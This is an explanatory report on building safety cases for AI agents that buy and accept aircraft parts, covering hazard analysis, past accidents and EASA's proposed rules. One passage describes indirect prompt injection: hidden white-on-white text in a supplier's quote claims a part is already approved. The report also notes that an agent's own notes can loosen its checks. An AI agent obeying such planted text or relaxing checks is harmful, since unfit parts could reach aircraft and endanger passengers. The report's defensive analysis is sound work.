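# Safety cases for AI business agents in aerospace, defence and manufacturing

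## What is a safety case, and what do AI agents do in heavy industry?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases to show regulators, and to satisfy themselves, that they know what could go wrong and have dealt with it. Most safety cases have covered machines or the software that controls them. Companies that build and maintain aircraft, weapons and machinery now also use artificial intelligence (AI) for office work, such as comparing suppliers, drafting technical records and reviewing quality reports. This AI does not work on the machines directly, but mechanics fit the parts that the purchasing office orders and trust the records that come with them, so a mistake in the office can cause a fault in a machine.

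### How a business agent works

A business agent is an AI system that uses company software to carry out multi-step office work, with some authority to act without approval of each step. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue and answer text. The model alone produces only text. It becomes an agent when a conventional program turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a database or placing an order, and feeds the results back to the model.

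An AI agent works in a loop in which it reads information, decides what to do, calls a tool and records the result. For example, an aircraft maintenance company might use an agent to buy parts, check their certificates and accept them into stock (the parts agent). When a mechanic asks for a fuel pump, the agent reads the request and the stock list, finds no pump in stock, and decides to ask for quotes. It calls a tool, the company's messaging system, to write to four suppliers, and records what it has done. When the replies arrive, the loop starts again, and the agent compares the quotes and places an order. A week later the pump arrives with its release certificate, a signed document stating that the part was made or repaired under approved procedures. The agent reads the certificate, finds it in order and books the pump into stock.

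*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as observing, reasoning, acting and updating memory. It points out that errors can accumulate from one pass to the next and that some actions are irreversible. Neither is a concern with a model that gives one answer and stops. If the parts agent misreads a digit of the part number at the start, the same wrong number goes into the query, the order and the stock record, so the three documents agree with each other.

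A company can hand over a little or a lot to an agent. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *AI for Aerospace* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, distinguishes between an agent's autonomy, agency and authority. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent makes decisions without outside direction. Agency is its capacity to act on those decisions. Authority is the limit on what it may do. For the parts agent, choosing the supplier is autonomy, a login to the ordering system is agency, and a rule that it may spend up to £2,000 with approved vendors is authority. A login that opens every purchase form gives the agent far more agency than authority, so only its compliance with an instruction keeps it within the £2,000 limit.

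### Who drafts and who acts

In most of the uses that companies have described publicly, the AI produces only a draft or a recommendation. The best-documented example is Boeing's tool for drafting technical data packages, which contain the drawings, specifications and supporting documents a manufacturer needs to make a part. Boeing had a backlog of these packages for cast and 3D-printed parts. According to 3D Printing Industry, writing one by hand takes 120 to 150 hours, even for a fairly simple assembly. Boeing worked on the tool with Authentise, a workflow software company in Philadelphia. An engineer selects the sources and writes a prompt for each section, and the software gathers the material and assembles a draft. An engineer then reviews the package and signs it. Boeing expects to save about $8 million in engineering costs in the first year.

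The $8 million is a projection based on inputs Wegner (2026) gave in *From Engineering Context to Governed Action*, a talk for Authentise at the US standards institute NIST: about 200 parts, a 90% cut in hours, and engineers at roughly $300 an hour. If each part took 150 hours before the cut, the saving is $8.1 million, the figure on Wegner's slide; if it took 120 hours, the saving is $6.48 million. That leaves 12 to 15 hours per part for the engineer's remaining work, including checking the draft. Neither Wegner nor 3D Printing Industry gives an error rate for the drafts, which a safety case would need.

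AI also advises engineers on quality reports. When a new part comes out slightly wrong, an engineer has to decide whether to use it as it is, repair it or scrap it. GE Aerospace's *Generative AI*, the engine maker's own summary, puts this work at 35% of engineering time and describes an assistant, trained on 30 years of such parts, that shows the engineer the relevant history. GE Aerospace's *AI in Action*, the company's list of AI uses, includes the rule that human experts make the final decisions. The list also covers the company's work with the software company Palantir. GE Aerospace (2026) announced this work as "agentic" AI for production and for the readiness of US Air Force aircraft, but its stated purpose is to predict demand and spot constraints earlier, so this too is advice.

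A product from Net-Inspect, a quality-management software company, is closer to the parts agent. It supports first article inspection, the full check of the first part from a new production process. The software reads the purchase order, the drawing, and the certificates for materials and special processes, and checks them against each other. An engineer then decides whether to accept the part, whereas the parts agent would do much the same reading and make that decision itself.

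Agents have gone furthest in buying parts. In April 2026 AAR (2026), an American aviation services company, launched a platform called Airvoyant, whose agents analyse suppliers' quotes and recommend a purchase, which a person completes with one click. AAR describes this as the foundation for autonomous ordering, so it may later remove the human step. The Turkish maintenance company MyTechnic may already do without that step for some purchases. In Aviation Week's *MyTechnic Taps AI For Revamped Procurement Processes*, the supply chain director, Murat Eroglu, says that AI agents from the software company SkySelect run the process, while MyTechnic supplies the approved vendor list, the business rules and the acceptable alternative part numbers. He also says that the company has automated its low-value items, but not whether anyone at MyTechnic still confirms each order. A price limit is a doubtful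 safeguard, since a cheap seal in the wrong place can do as much damage as an expensive pump. Other companies probably use agents in a similar way, as SkySelect's *Cracking the Code on Aviation’s Broken Supply Chain* (2026) reports that it has more than 30 airlines and maintenance companies as customers.

Some products sold as AI in this field are not business agents. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* describes AISmartPlan, a system that builds maintenance plans from flight schedules, aircraft availability and staffing. AviTrader reports that it assigns engineers to aircraft automatically and lets planners rearrange the result by drag and drop. IAG, the airline's parent group, quotes a user who says daily planning now takes minutes instead of hours. The system sounds like mathematical optimisation and may not use a language model. The US Defense Logistics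 Agency, which runs supply chains for the American armed forces, prefers that kind of software. Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, told a conference that the agency already handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day and invests in deterministic models, which give the same output for the same input. In Nextgov's report, *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025), Roberts also asks how to stop orders from dropping out of the system for a human to fix. A language model would presumably help most with those orders, but its mistakes would also be hardest to notice there.

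### The parts of a safety case

The standard definition comes from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, note. It asks for an argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. In practice a safety case has five ingredients. A claim is a statement that could turn out true or false. Evidence is a test result, an inspection record, an analysis or the like. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. Context fixes the use and the setting for which the claim holds, and an assumption is something the author takes as true without showing it. For a passenger lift, a very short safety case might run:

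- Claim: the lift in this office building is acceptably safe to ride.
- Context: it carries up to eight people between six floors, and a contractor services it every month.
- Argument: the owner has listed the ways in which the lift could hurt someone, and a protective device deals with each; if the car runs too fast, for instance, clamps grip the rails.
- Evidence: the list itself, and an inspector's record that the clamps held a fully loaded car.
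- Assumption: nobody overrides the door locks between services.

Without the argument, the inspector's record shows that some clamps work, but the reader has to guess why that matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds this gap in published work on advanced AI models. In one example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is backed by evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. The assumption matters because the claim can be false even when all the evidence about the lift is still true, for example if a caretaker wedges a door lock open.

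A real safety case can run to many volumes, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, usually in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a goal, meaning a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a way of breaking a goal into smaller ones. A circle holds a solution, a reference to evidence. Rounded boxes and ovals at the side hold context and assumptions. In a diagram for the lift, the goal "the lift is acceptably safe to ride" sits at the top. The strategy "argue over each hazard" sits below it, followed by one goal per hazard ("the car cannot run away", "the doors cannot open onto an empty shaft"). Each of these goals has a circle under it that points to a test record. Feakins and colleagues draw a diagram for an advanced AI model in the same way. They start from the goal that the model does not lead to catastrophe, split it by dangerous event, and split each event into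 controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

According to a 2014 finding, three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN is appealing partly because readers can see at once where a goal has no support, but the diagram doesn't show where a hazard has been left out.

Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case must cover a system from the first design decisions to retirement. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout, and firing birds into it before release is only one step among many. This standard is hard to meet for a company that rents its language model from a developer, because the company saw none of the choices that went into the model. Habli and colleagues address the problem by dividing the argument. One part covers the general-purpose model's capabilities, built-in safeguards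 and test results. Another covers the system around the model in the place where it works, including its hazards, monitoring and human oversight. They observe that recent safety cases for advanced AI have mostly addressed whether a model is dangerous apart from any particular job. The maintenance company needs to know whether its agent can safely buy and accept parts in its own stores department, and only the company has the information to work that out.

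### Goals and lists of objectives

Safety cases began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. Habli and colleagues trace their spread to other industries, usually after a disaster. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment of the late 1980s. High-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Since 2024, AI developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have referred to safety cases in their safety policies. Whether safety cases have made any of these industries safer is less settled.

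The 1965 change also introduced a different way to regulate. Under a prescriptive regime, the regulator publishes a list of objectives and the company shows that it has met each one. For a lift, the list might include a set rope thickness and inspection interval. Under a goal-based regime, the regulator sets the goal, such as a lift car that does not fall, and the company argues that its design achieves it. According to Habli and colleagues, the reasoning is that the people who build and run a system know best how to make it safe, especially where technology changes quickly and a written list would soon be out of date.

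Each approach has drawbacks. An inspector can check a list quickly and treat every company alike, but a company can tick every item and still have a danger that nobody thought to list. A goal-based regime can deal with a new danger as soon as someone notices it, but it lets the company choose the argument it will be judged on, and it needs a regulator with enough expertise to find the flaws in that argument. Many industries mix the two. Carmakers, for example, follow a detailed international standard, ISO 26262, and also write safety cases.

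Aerospace does not yet have a mature list of requirements for AI. The Aerospace Technology Institute calls the rules uneven and still changing. It advises companies to start with bounded, well-supervised uses and let standards develop from what they learn. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it means the first companies to give an agent real authority will have to make their own argument that it is safe, and regulators will be reading kinds of argument they have not seen before.

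### Hazard, risk and assurance level

A safety case is based on a risk assessment, which uses the terms "hazard" and "risk" in specific senses. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if other conditions are present. (Feakins and colleagues define it more broadly, as a potential source of harm.) An unlocked lift door over an empty shaft is a hazard because someone could step through and fall. For the parts agent, a hazard would be an unfit pump on the shelf with an "accepted" label. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

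Feakins and colleagues set out the usual order of work. Engineers first try to remove the hazard. If they cannot, they make the harm less likely or less severe. A named person or organisation must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called residual risk. The hazard log is a running list of each hazard and what people have done about it.

British safety law requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company may treat a risk as tolerable, which is a weaker claim than safe, only if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The word "grossly" makes this stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a second check of incoming parts would cost £12,000 a year and prevent harm worth £10,000 a year on average. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company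 should adopt it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

An assurance level is a grade that sets how much evidence a system needs, based on how bad its failure could be. Many industries use safety integrity levels, and carmakers have their own version under ISO 26262. Engineers assess the risk, set a target level, work out how much the protective measures must reduce the risk, and only then decide how to do it. If the lift car would run too fast once in ten years and the owner will tolerate an unchecked runaway once in 10,000 years (both numbers are made up), the clamps must cut the risk by a factor of 1,000, which means they may fail at most once in every 1,000 times the car runs too fast.

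That calculation needs a stable failure rate, but the same language model can give different answers to the same request. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods to be difficult to apply to advanced AI for reasons like this. They also mention long-standing doubts about integrity levels even for ordinary systems. An office agent is hard to grade in the first place, because the grade depends on the worst harm a failure could cause, and a wrong entry in a stock record causes no harm until someone relies on it.

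## How can an agent that handles records and orders cause physical harm?

An office agent can cause physical harm when someone fits a part or skips an inspection because the agent got a record wrong. People have caused this kind of harm without AI. A panel blew out of an airliner after workers opened it and nobody recorded the work, a trader sold 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates, and a military transport crashed after three of its engines lost a data file.

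### The door plug with no removal record

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,830 feet as the aircraft climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening in the fuselage that could otherwise hold an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), that four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Without them, the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch over earlier flights until it came free.

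The bolts were in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023 Boeing staff asked their supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, to replace five faulty rivets beside the plug. On 6 September a mechanic working for Spirit confused the aircraft with another one and recorded the rivets as replaced. Boeing's quality staff noted the same day that the rivets were "just painted over".

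To reach the rivets, someone had to open the plug and take out the bolts. Boeing's procedure required a removal record for this, which lists the steps for putting everything back and calls for a final inspection. On 17 September staff noted in the factory's job tracker that the record had to be written first. Someone opened the plug the next morning without writing one, while the specialist who usually did this job was on leave. The plug was closed on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph that a worker sent at about 18:39 shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible bolt positions. The next day an inspector signed off the rivet job. She checked that the others had signed for their steps but did not look at the aircraft, where interior panels already covered the plug.

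Boeing's staff caught the false entry about the rivets in less than a day because they checked it against the rivets themselves. The missing bolts went unnoticed for three and a half months because the final inspector compared one set of paperwork with another, and neither mentioned the plug. A missing record is also hard to find later. In January 2024, a search of Boeing's system found 62 cases since 2018 of someone opening or removing such a plug, each with its removal record, but it could not find openings that nobody had documented.

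The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause of the accident, and ineffective supervision by the US regulator as a contributing factor. The instruction on removal records ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than directions, and staff had had trouble complying with it for at least ten years. A company might well ask an agent to decide when such an instruction applies. If the agent wrongly decided that no record was needed, the removal would go unrecorded in the same way.

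### The forged certificates

Buyers rely on a part's release certificate being genuine because it saves them from retracing the part's whole history. From January 2019 to July 2023, AOG Technics, a British parts trader, sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used airliner engine. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, the director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, worked from his home in Surrey. He altered genuine certificates on his computer, made false shipping memos to suggest that the parts came straight from manufacturers such as Safran, and invented sales and quality managers to sign the emails. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* reports that he passed the parts off as new or overhauled.

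The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures conviction in international aircraft fraud* lists airlines, maintenance companies and engine parts suppliers among the buyers. The forgeries probably deceived these professional buyers because the certificate, the memo and the emails agreed with each other, and all came from the same man. The fraud ended in 2023, when an airline asked Safran whether a certificate was authentic and Safran recognised it as a fake. Regulators in the UK, the US and the EU issued warnings, airlines grounded aircraft, and the industry lost an estimated £39.3 million over parts that had sold for £6.9 million. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and on 23 February 2026 Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

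The Serious Fraud Office describes a risk to public safety but does not attribute any accident to the parts, so the case is evidence only of a hazard. It also shows that a price limit would help little. The parts sold for about £115 each on average, so a limit of £2,000 per part would probably have stopped very few of them.

### The missing engine data

On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M, a military transport with four propeller engines, crashed near Seville on a test flight before delivery to Turkey. Four of the six crew died. Each engine is run by a separate computer. The computer needs a file of "torque calibration parameters" to interpret sensor readings of the engine's turning force, as the BBC's *Fatal A400M crash linked to data-wipe mistake* explains. Each engine has its own version of the file.

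*Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) draws on extracts, seen by Reuters, from a confidential report by Spanish military investigators. Airbus workers' first attempt to install the engine software failed and wiped the files for three engines, and the later upload did not restore them. Nothing in the cockpit alerted the crew while the aircraft was on the ground. The design gave pilots their first warning at a height of 120 metres, according to The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*.

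After take-off, the three engines froze at high power. Air traffic controllers told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the crew reduced power, and the engines then locked at idle. The computers worked as designed, to stop one faulty engine from causing further damage, but the designers had not expected three engines to lose their data at once. Having four engines is good protection against separate failures, but a single faulty installation procedure affected three of them together.

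The engine makers had warned Airbus and the European regulator in October 2014 that installation errors could erase the data without technicians noticing. Hepher reports that the investigators judged the response inadequate and concluded that the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis. Airbus attributed the crash to several causes. The Irish Times reports that regulators had accepted the design partly because the installation procedure included extra checks, and those checks appear to have missed the empty files.

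### The parts agent

The parts agent works for a company that maintains airliners. It buys parts, accepts them and assigns them to maintenance jobs. It can book in a part with a forged certificate, or leave out an entry that would have led to an inspection. It handles 50,000 part lines a year, or about 200 every working day. A line is one entry on an order, such as 40 seals with the same part number. If the agent got one line in a thousand wrong, it would make about one mistake a week.

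People still do the physical work. A stores worker unpacks each delivery, checks it for damage and scans the paperwork, and a mechanic fits the part. The agent works only from the scans and the stock records, so it cannot inspect the part itself.

### A hazard analysis

Many traditional hazard analysis methods examine what happens when a component breaks. They are less useful for a case like the A400M, where the engine computers worked as designed and the danger came from how an installation tool, a missing file and a protective function combined. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dangers. Engineers have recently begun to apply it to advanced AI, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes it for agents that use tools. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

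The analyst first decides which losses to prevent. For the parts agent, these are death or injury and damage to an aircraft. The analysis leaves out financial losses, such as those from a late flight or an overpaid invoice, and the handbook advises recording such exclusions. The analyst then draws a boundary around what the company controls and lists the hazards inside it. In the handbook's example, engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Similarly, the maintenance company cannot stop a stranger from forging a certificate, but it can control whether a part with a forged certificate is labelled "accepted" and shelved. The boundary must include the stores worker, the mechanic and the stock software as well as the agent. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby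 (2025) warn that engineers often cause failures by drawing the boundary around the equipment or the algorithm alone.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The parts agent sends orders to suppliers and entries to the stock system, and gets back quotes, scans and stock counts. The mechanic acts on the stock entries. The diagram can expose missing feedback. For example, if a mechanic rejects a part and throws it in a bin without telling anyone, the agent doesn't find out and may order the same part from the same supplier again.

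In the third step the analyst takes each action and asks how it could be dangerous. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways: a controller fails to give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives a safe one too early or too late, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. Take the agent's action of accepting a part:

- It accepts a part whose certificate is invalid.
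- It accepts a part before the stores worker has looked for damage.
- It checks the first certificate in a delivery of several batches, then stops and accepts them all.
- It fails to accept a good part. This mostly causes delay, although a delay can tempt people to take short cuts.

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. A controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of the state of things, which can be wrong even when nothing has broken. In an example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a spacecraft's computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air because its process model has the craft on the ground. The parts agent might accept a bad certificate because the scan was blurred, the agent compared the certificate with an order that already contained its own mistake, or someone forged the certificate. Analysts can then turn each hazard into a constraint,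 as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does for advanced AI. Here the constraint would be that no part may be in stock as accepted without a valid certificate.

Repeating this for all the agent's actions gives the eight hazards below, worst first. A high-severity hazard could bring down an aircraft, a medium one would normally disable one system that has a backup, and a low one would mostly cause delay. The grades are judgements about an invented company, and a real company would need to redo them for its own parts.

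| Hazard | What the agent does | Later check that might catch it | Severity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts from one bad batch are in both engines of an aircraft | Assigns the same batch to both jobs | A planner keeps batches apart, if the company has such a rule | High | Poor: mechanics have to open both engines |
| The stock record overstates how many flights a part has left | Enters the wrong number | A records clerk compares the entry with the part's full history | High | Poor: the part looks normal and the error can last for years |
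| A part with an invalid certificate is in stock as accepted | Accepts the part | Someone asks the issuer, or a mechanic notices something odd about the part | High | Easy until a mechanic fits the part, then poor |
| A part under a safety warning is still available | Fails to block the part, or blocks it late | A mechanic checks current warnings before fitting it | High | Easy until fitting, then fair, since the warning identifies the parts |
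| A job has the wrong version of a part | Assigns a similar part number | A mechanic compares the number with the manual | Medium | Easy before the flight |
| Part of a delivery is in stock unchecked | Stops after the first certificate | An auditor samples the shelf | Medium | Easy while the parts are on the shelf |
| A damaged part is available for use | Accepts it before the damage check | The stores worker finds the damage and calls the part back | Medium | Easy on the same day |
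| A worn part has no replacement | Orders late or not at all | The maintenance plan shows the job as overdue | Low | Easy: someone places the order |

Severity depends more on the part than on the type of mistake. Failing to check a delivery of seals is harmless if they are for a coffee machine, but could rank among the most severe mistakes in the table if they are for an engine. It would make sense for the company to mark the parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft and require more evidence for the agent's work on them.

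The agent's mistakes start as database entries and become harder to reverse once people act on them. If the agent wrongly accepts a part, a clerk can undo the acceptance in seconds while the part is still on the shelf. Once a mechanic has fitted the part, the company has to ground the aircraft to remove it, and if the aircraft has already flown, the company has exposed people to the danger. The last point at which the company can easily catch most of these hazards is therefore just before the part is fitted.

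Some of the later checks are better than others. If the certificate is a good forgery, a mechanic who rereads it will probably miss what the agent missed, much as Boeing's inspector missed the bolts by reading signatures. Comparing the part number with the manual is better, because the manual does not come from the supplier or the agent. The flight count is the hardest to check. Some engine parts must come out after a set number of flights, and a part with 2,000 flights left can look the same as one with 200, so a clerk can only check the recorded count against other records. If those records also come from the seller, the company has no independent check.

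A list like this covers only the hazards the analyst thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis one of the hardest and most failure-prone parts of safety engineering. They observe that the failures in modern aircraft software came from not checking that the safety requirements covered all the hazards, and that no accident came from failing to build the software to those requirements. The A400M accident fits this pattern, since the engine makers had warned of human error during installation but the cause was a technical fault in the same procedure.

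A checklist helps, and a language model may help too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a finer list, checking whether each action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early, and reports that language models worked through it effectively. A company that uses a language model this way must also consider the hazards of the analysis tool itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards including an unlogged model call and a report emailed before its errors are resolved.

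### Mistakes and deception

The parts agent can accept an invalid certificate in two ways. It may mishandle correct information, for example by reading a 3 as an 8 or overlooking an expired date. Or the information may be false, in which case the agent can do everything right and still accept a dangerous part. A safety case needs to treat these separately because they call for different evidence and remedies.

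The company can measure mistakes by running the agent on old certificates for which it knows the right answers. The resulting error rate predicts next month's mistakes reasonably well, as long as suppliers keep sending similar certificates. It doesn't predict how often the agent will be deceived, because a forger chooses what to send and can keep trying until the agent accepts a forgery. Reading certificates more accurately helps only against crude forgeries. Zamora started from genuine certificates, so there may have been few visible signs of forgery.

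Asking the issuer to confirm the certificate would have worked if the buyer had found the contact details independently. A buyer who wrote to AOG's quality manager would have been writing to someone Zamora had made up. An agent might do better than people here, because few purchasing departments have time to query thousands of certificates, and an agent could query every one if manufacturers were willing to answer. But a forger who finds a layout that gets past the agent can use it on every order, while in a department of human buyers several people have a chance to become suspicious.

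Agents are also open to a kind of deception that would not work on a person. A supplier could put white text on a white background in a quote, stating that the part is already approved and needs no further checks. A buyer would not see it, and would ignore it if they did, but the agent may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* explains that it is hard to contain because software usually adds whatever a tool returns to the text the model works from, so a single document can influence every later decision in the task. A hidden line in a quote for a cheap seal could affect how the agent treats a pump from the same supplier if both are part of one task. Guards outside the model can block some of the resulting actions, but the hazard analysis still has to count every document from outside the company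 as a possible source of instructions.

### Office tasks that need no safety case

Most office work in these companies cannot hurt anyone. A task is safety-related if a wrong result could change which part goes into a machine, what condition people believe the part is in, what work or inspection they do on the machine, or what data they load into it. If someone has looked for ways this could happen and found none, the task needs no safety case, though it may still need controls against fraud, leaks or wasted money.

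By this test, ordinary tasks include writing advertisements, booking business travel, answering questions about holiday entitlement, forecasting next year's spending, chasing unpaid invoices and comparing freight prices for a part the company has already chosen. Some of the parts agent's work is also ordinary, such as negotiating the price of a pump, because if it does this badly the company pays too much for the same pump.

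Some tasks that look routine can affect safety. Leaving one sentence out of a meeting summary could matter if the meeting was a shift handover rather than a discussion of an office move, as the note about the removal record in Boeing's job tracker shows. A staff rota is just administration in the accounts department, but in a factory it determines whether anyone on duty has the skills the work needs. At Renton, nobody on duty when the plug was closed knew how to secure it. Suggesting an alternative part number is a technical decision, even if the agent does it to save money.

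An agent's access can matter as much as its task. An agent that chases unpaid invoices has no way to cause physical harm until someone gives it a login that also opens the stock records. The company then has to restrict that login's access or include the agent in a safety case.

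## What do aviation rules require of such an agent?

Neither the European nor the American aviation regulator appears to have binding rules written for an agent that buys and accepts aircraft parts. Their work on AI mostly concerns systems used aboard aircraft or in air traffic control. But the maintenance company needs a regulator's approval to work on aircraft, and the legal duties that come with that approval stay the same when an agent takes over a task from a clerk.

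### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, grades AI systems by how they divide decisions with their users. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels, from 0 to 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, gives the finer divisions within these levels in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The table applies them to different versions of the parts agent.

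| Level | Who decides | Who can intervene | A version of the parts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: automated information | Nobody, since the output feeds no decision | Nobody needs to | Counts how many certificates each supplier sends late |
| 1A: assistance | A person | The same person | Copies the part number and date from a certificate onto the clerk's screen |
| 1B: assistance with a decision | A person | The same person | Recommends accepting or rejecting a part |
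| 2A and 2B: cooperation and collaboration | The AI, or the AI and a person together | A person who oversees the work | Accepts a part while a clerk watches and can stop it |
| 3A: advanced automation | The AI | A person who can override it | Accepts parts alone, but a supervisor can reverse an acceptance |
| 3B: advanced automation | The AI | Nobody | Accepts parts alone, and nobody can reverse an acceptance |

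An agent that suggests actions is therefore at Level 1, one that acts under oversight is at Level 2, and one that acts alone is at Level 3. A company can also mix levels, for example by letting the agent order parts alone but only recommend which deliveries to accept.

The difference between Levels 2 and 3 depends on what people do as well as on the software. The parts agent handles about 200 lines a day, so a clerk who oversees all of them in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks. If the clerk instead checks only a sample on Fridays, the agent is working at Level 3, even if the company's manual still describes it as supervised.

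Overriding an agent also means something different in an office. A pilot overrides an autopilot immediately by taking the controls, whereas a supervisor may have months to reverse an agent's wrong acceptance of a part. But reversing it is of little use once the aircraft has flown with the part. For a particular pump, an agent could therefore go from Level 3A to effectively Level 3B within days.

The levels are based on how much authority an AI system has and don't account for how much harm it could cause. EASA told Halldale that it treats safety impact as an additional criterion when deciding how much assurance to require. This matters for the parts agent because a Level 1 recommendation about an engine part can cause more harm than a Level 3 decision about seals for a coffee machine.

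Mitchell says EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050. Those dates concern systems that need a regulator's approval. Companies do not normally apply for approval of their ordering software, so it could reach Level 3 sooner. An agent that places small orders without confirmation would already be at that level, and MyTechnic may be running one.

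### The proposal of November 2025

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. An NPA is a draft that companies and the public can comment on before the rules change. This one proposes general requirements that do not yet apply to any particular part of aviation. A second proposal will connect these requirements to the existing rules for each activity.

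That second stage is likely to cover maintenance companies. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list maintenance organisations among those affected. The agency also plans to amend the EU regulation on continuing airworthiness, which covers keeping aircraft fit to fly once they are in service. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had not published its responses. Nor had it published the second proposal, which was due in 2026.

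Even when finished, the first proposal would probably not cover the parts agent. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as covering Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data. EASA has left generative AI, which includes language models, for later. The proposal builds on Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, March 2024 guidance that also covered only machine learning and postponed language models.

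The postponement is partly due to classification. Waller's slides on EASA's plans, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, put language models under "hybrid AI", which combines machine learning with explicit logic. EASA could have classified them differently, since a language model is itself a product of machine learning. The postponement is still sensible, because much of the proposed evidence concerns a system trained for one task and on data its maker selected, and a general-purpose language model meets neither condition.

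The requirements are still a good guide to what EASA will want from an agent later. The regulatory team at CAE, a flight-training company, told Halldale that before a company requests authorisation, it must assess the risks from both ordinary failures and hazards specific to AI. According to EASA, the company must also define the conditions in which the system will work (its operational domain) and show that the training and test data represent those conditions.

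The maintenance company could do some of this. It could define the domain as, for example, English-language certificates from a list of European and American issuers, and build a test set from its own archive. But it could not show that the training data were representative, because the model's developer chose them. The developer would have to supply that evidence, or EASA would have to accept a substitute, such as a much larger set of tests on the finished agent.

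Once the system is in use, the company would also have to set measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records that an investigator can follow. One indicator for the parts agent is the share of accepted parts that someone later rejects. This share would fall if the agent improved, but also if the mechanics stopped checking, so the company would need to interpret it carefully.

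EASA also wants human oversight to be workable. It warns in its conference paper that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery as parts of the human role. For the parts agent, this means that the clerk knows the agent works only from scans, gets an alert when a certificate is unclear and can stop an order. For recovery, a clerk who finds that the agent misread a certificate last month also needs a way to find every other part it accepted on the same misreading.

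EASA would limit which AI systems a company may use in two ways. First, it intends to start with a cap on criticality, or how much harm a system's failure could cause. Depending on where it sets the cap, the parts agent might be allowed to accept cabin fittings but not engine parts. Second, EASA would not let a system keep learning while in service. Developers would have to train it offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

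The ban on learning in service is harder to apply to an agent than to an image classifier, because many agents keep notes that can change how they behave later. Suppose the parts agent, whose model stays the same from one task to the next, records that a certain supplier always leaves one box of the certificate blank and that a clerk once approved this. The next time, it may accept a blank box without asking, and its behaviour will have changed without going through any change process. A company that wants to respect the purpose of the ban should either switch such notes off or have someone approve each one.

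### The Concept Paper and Level 3

EASA uses its Concept Paper to work out technical guidance before it writes rules. The paper is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare an application. Issue 02 includes two examples from production and maintenance: scheduling corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft has been used, and finding damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. Both concern the condition of the aircraft, and neither resembles buying a part.

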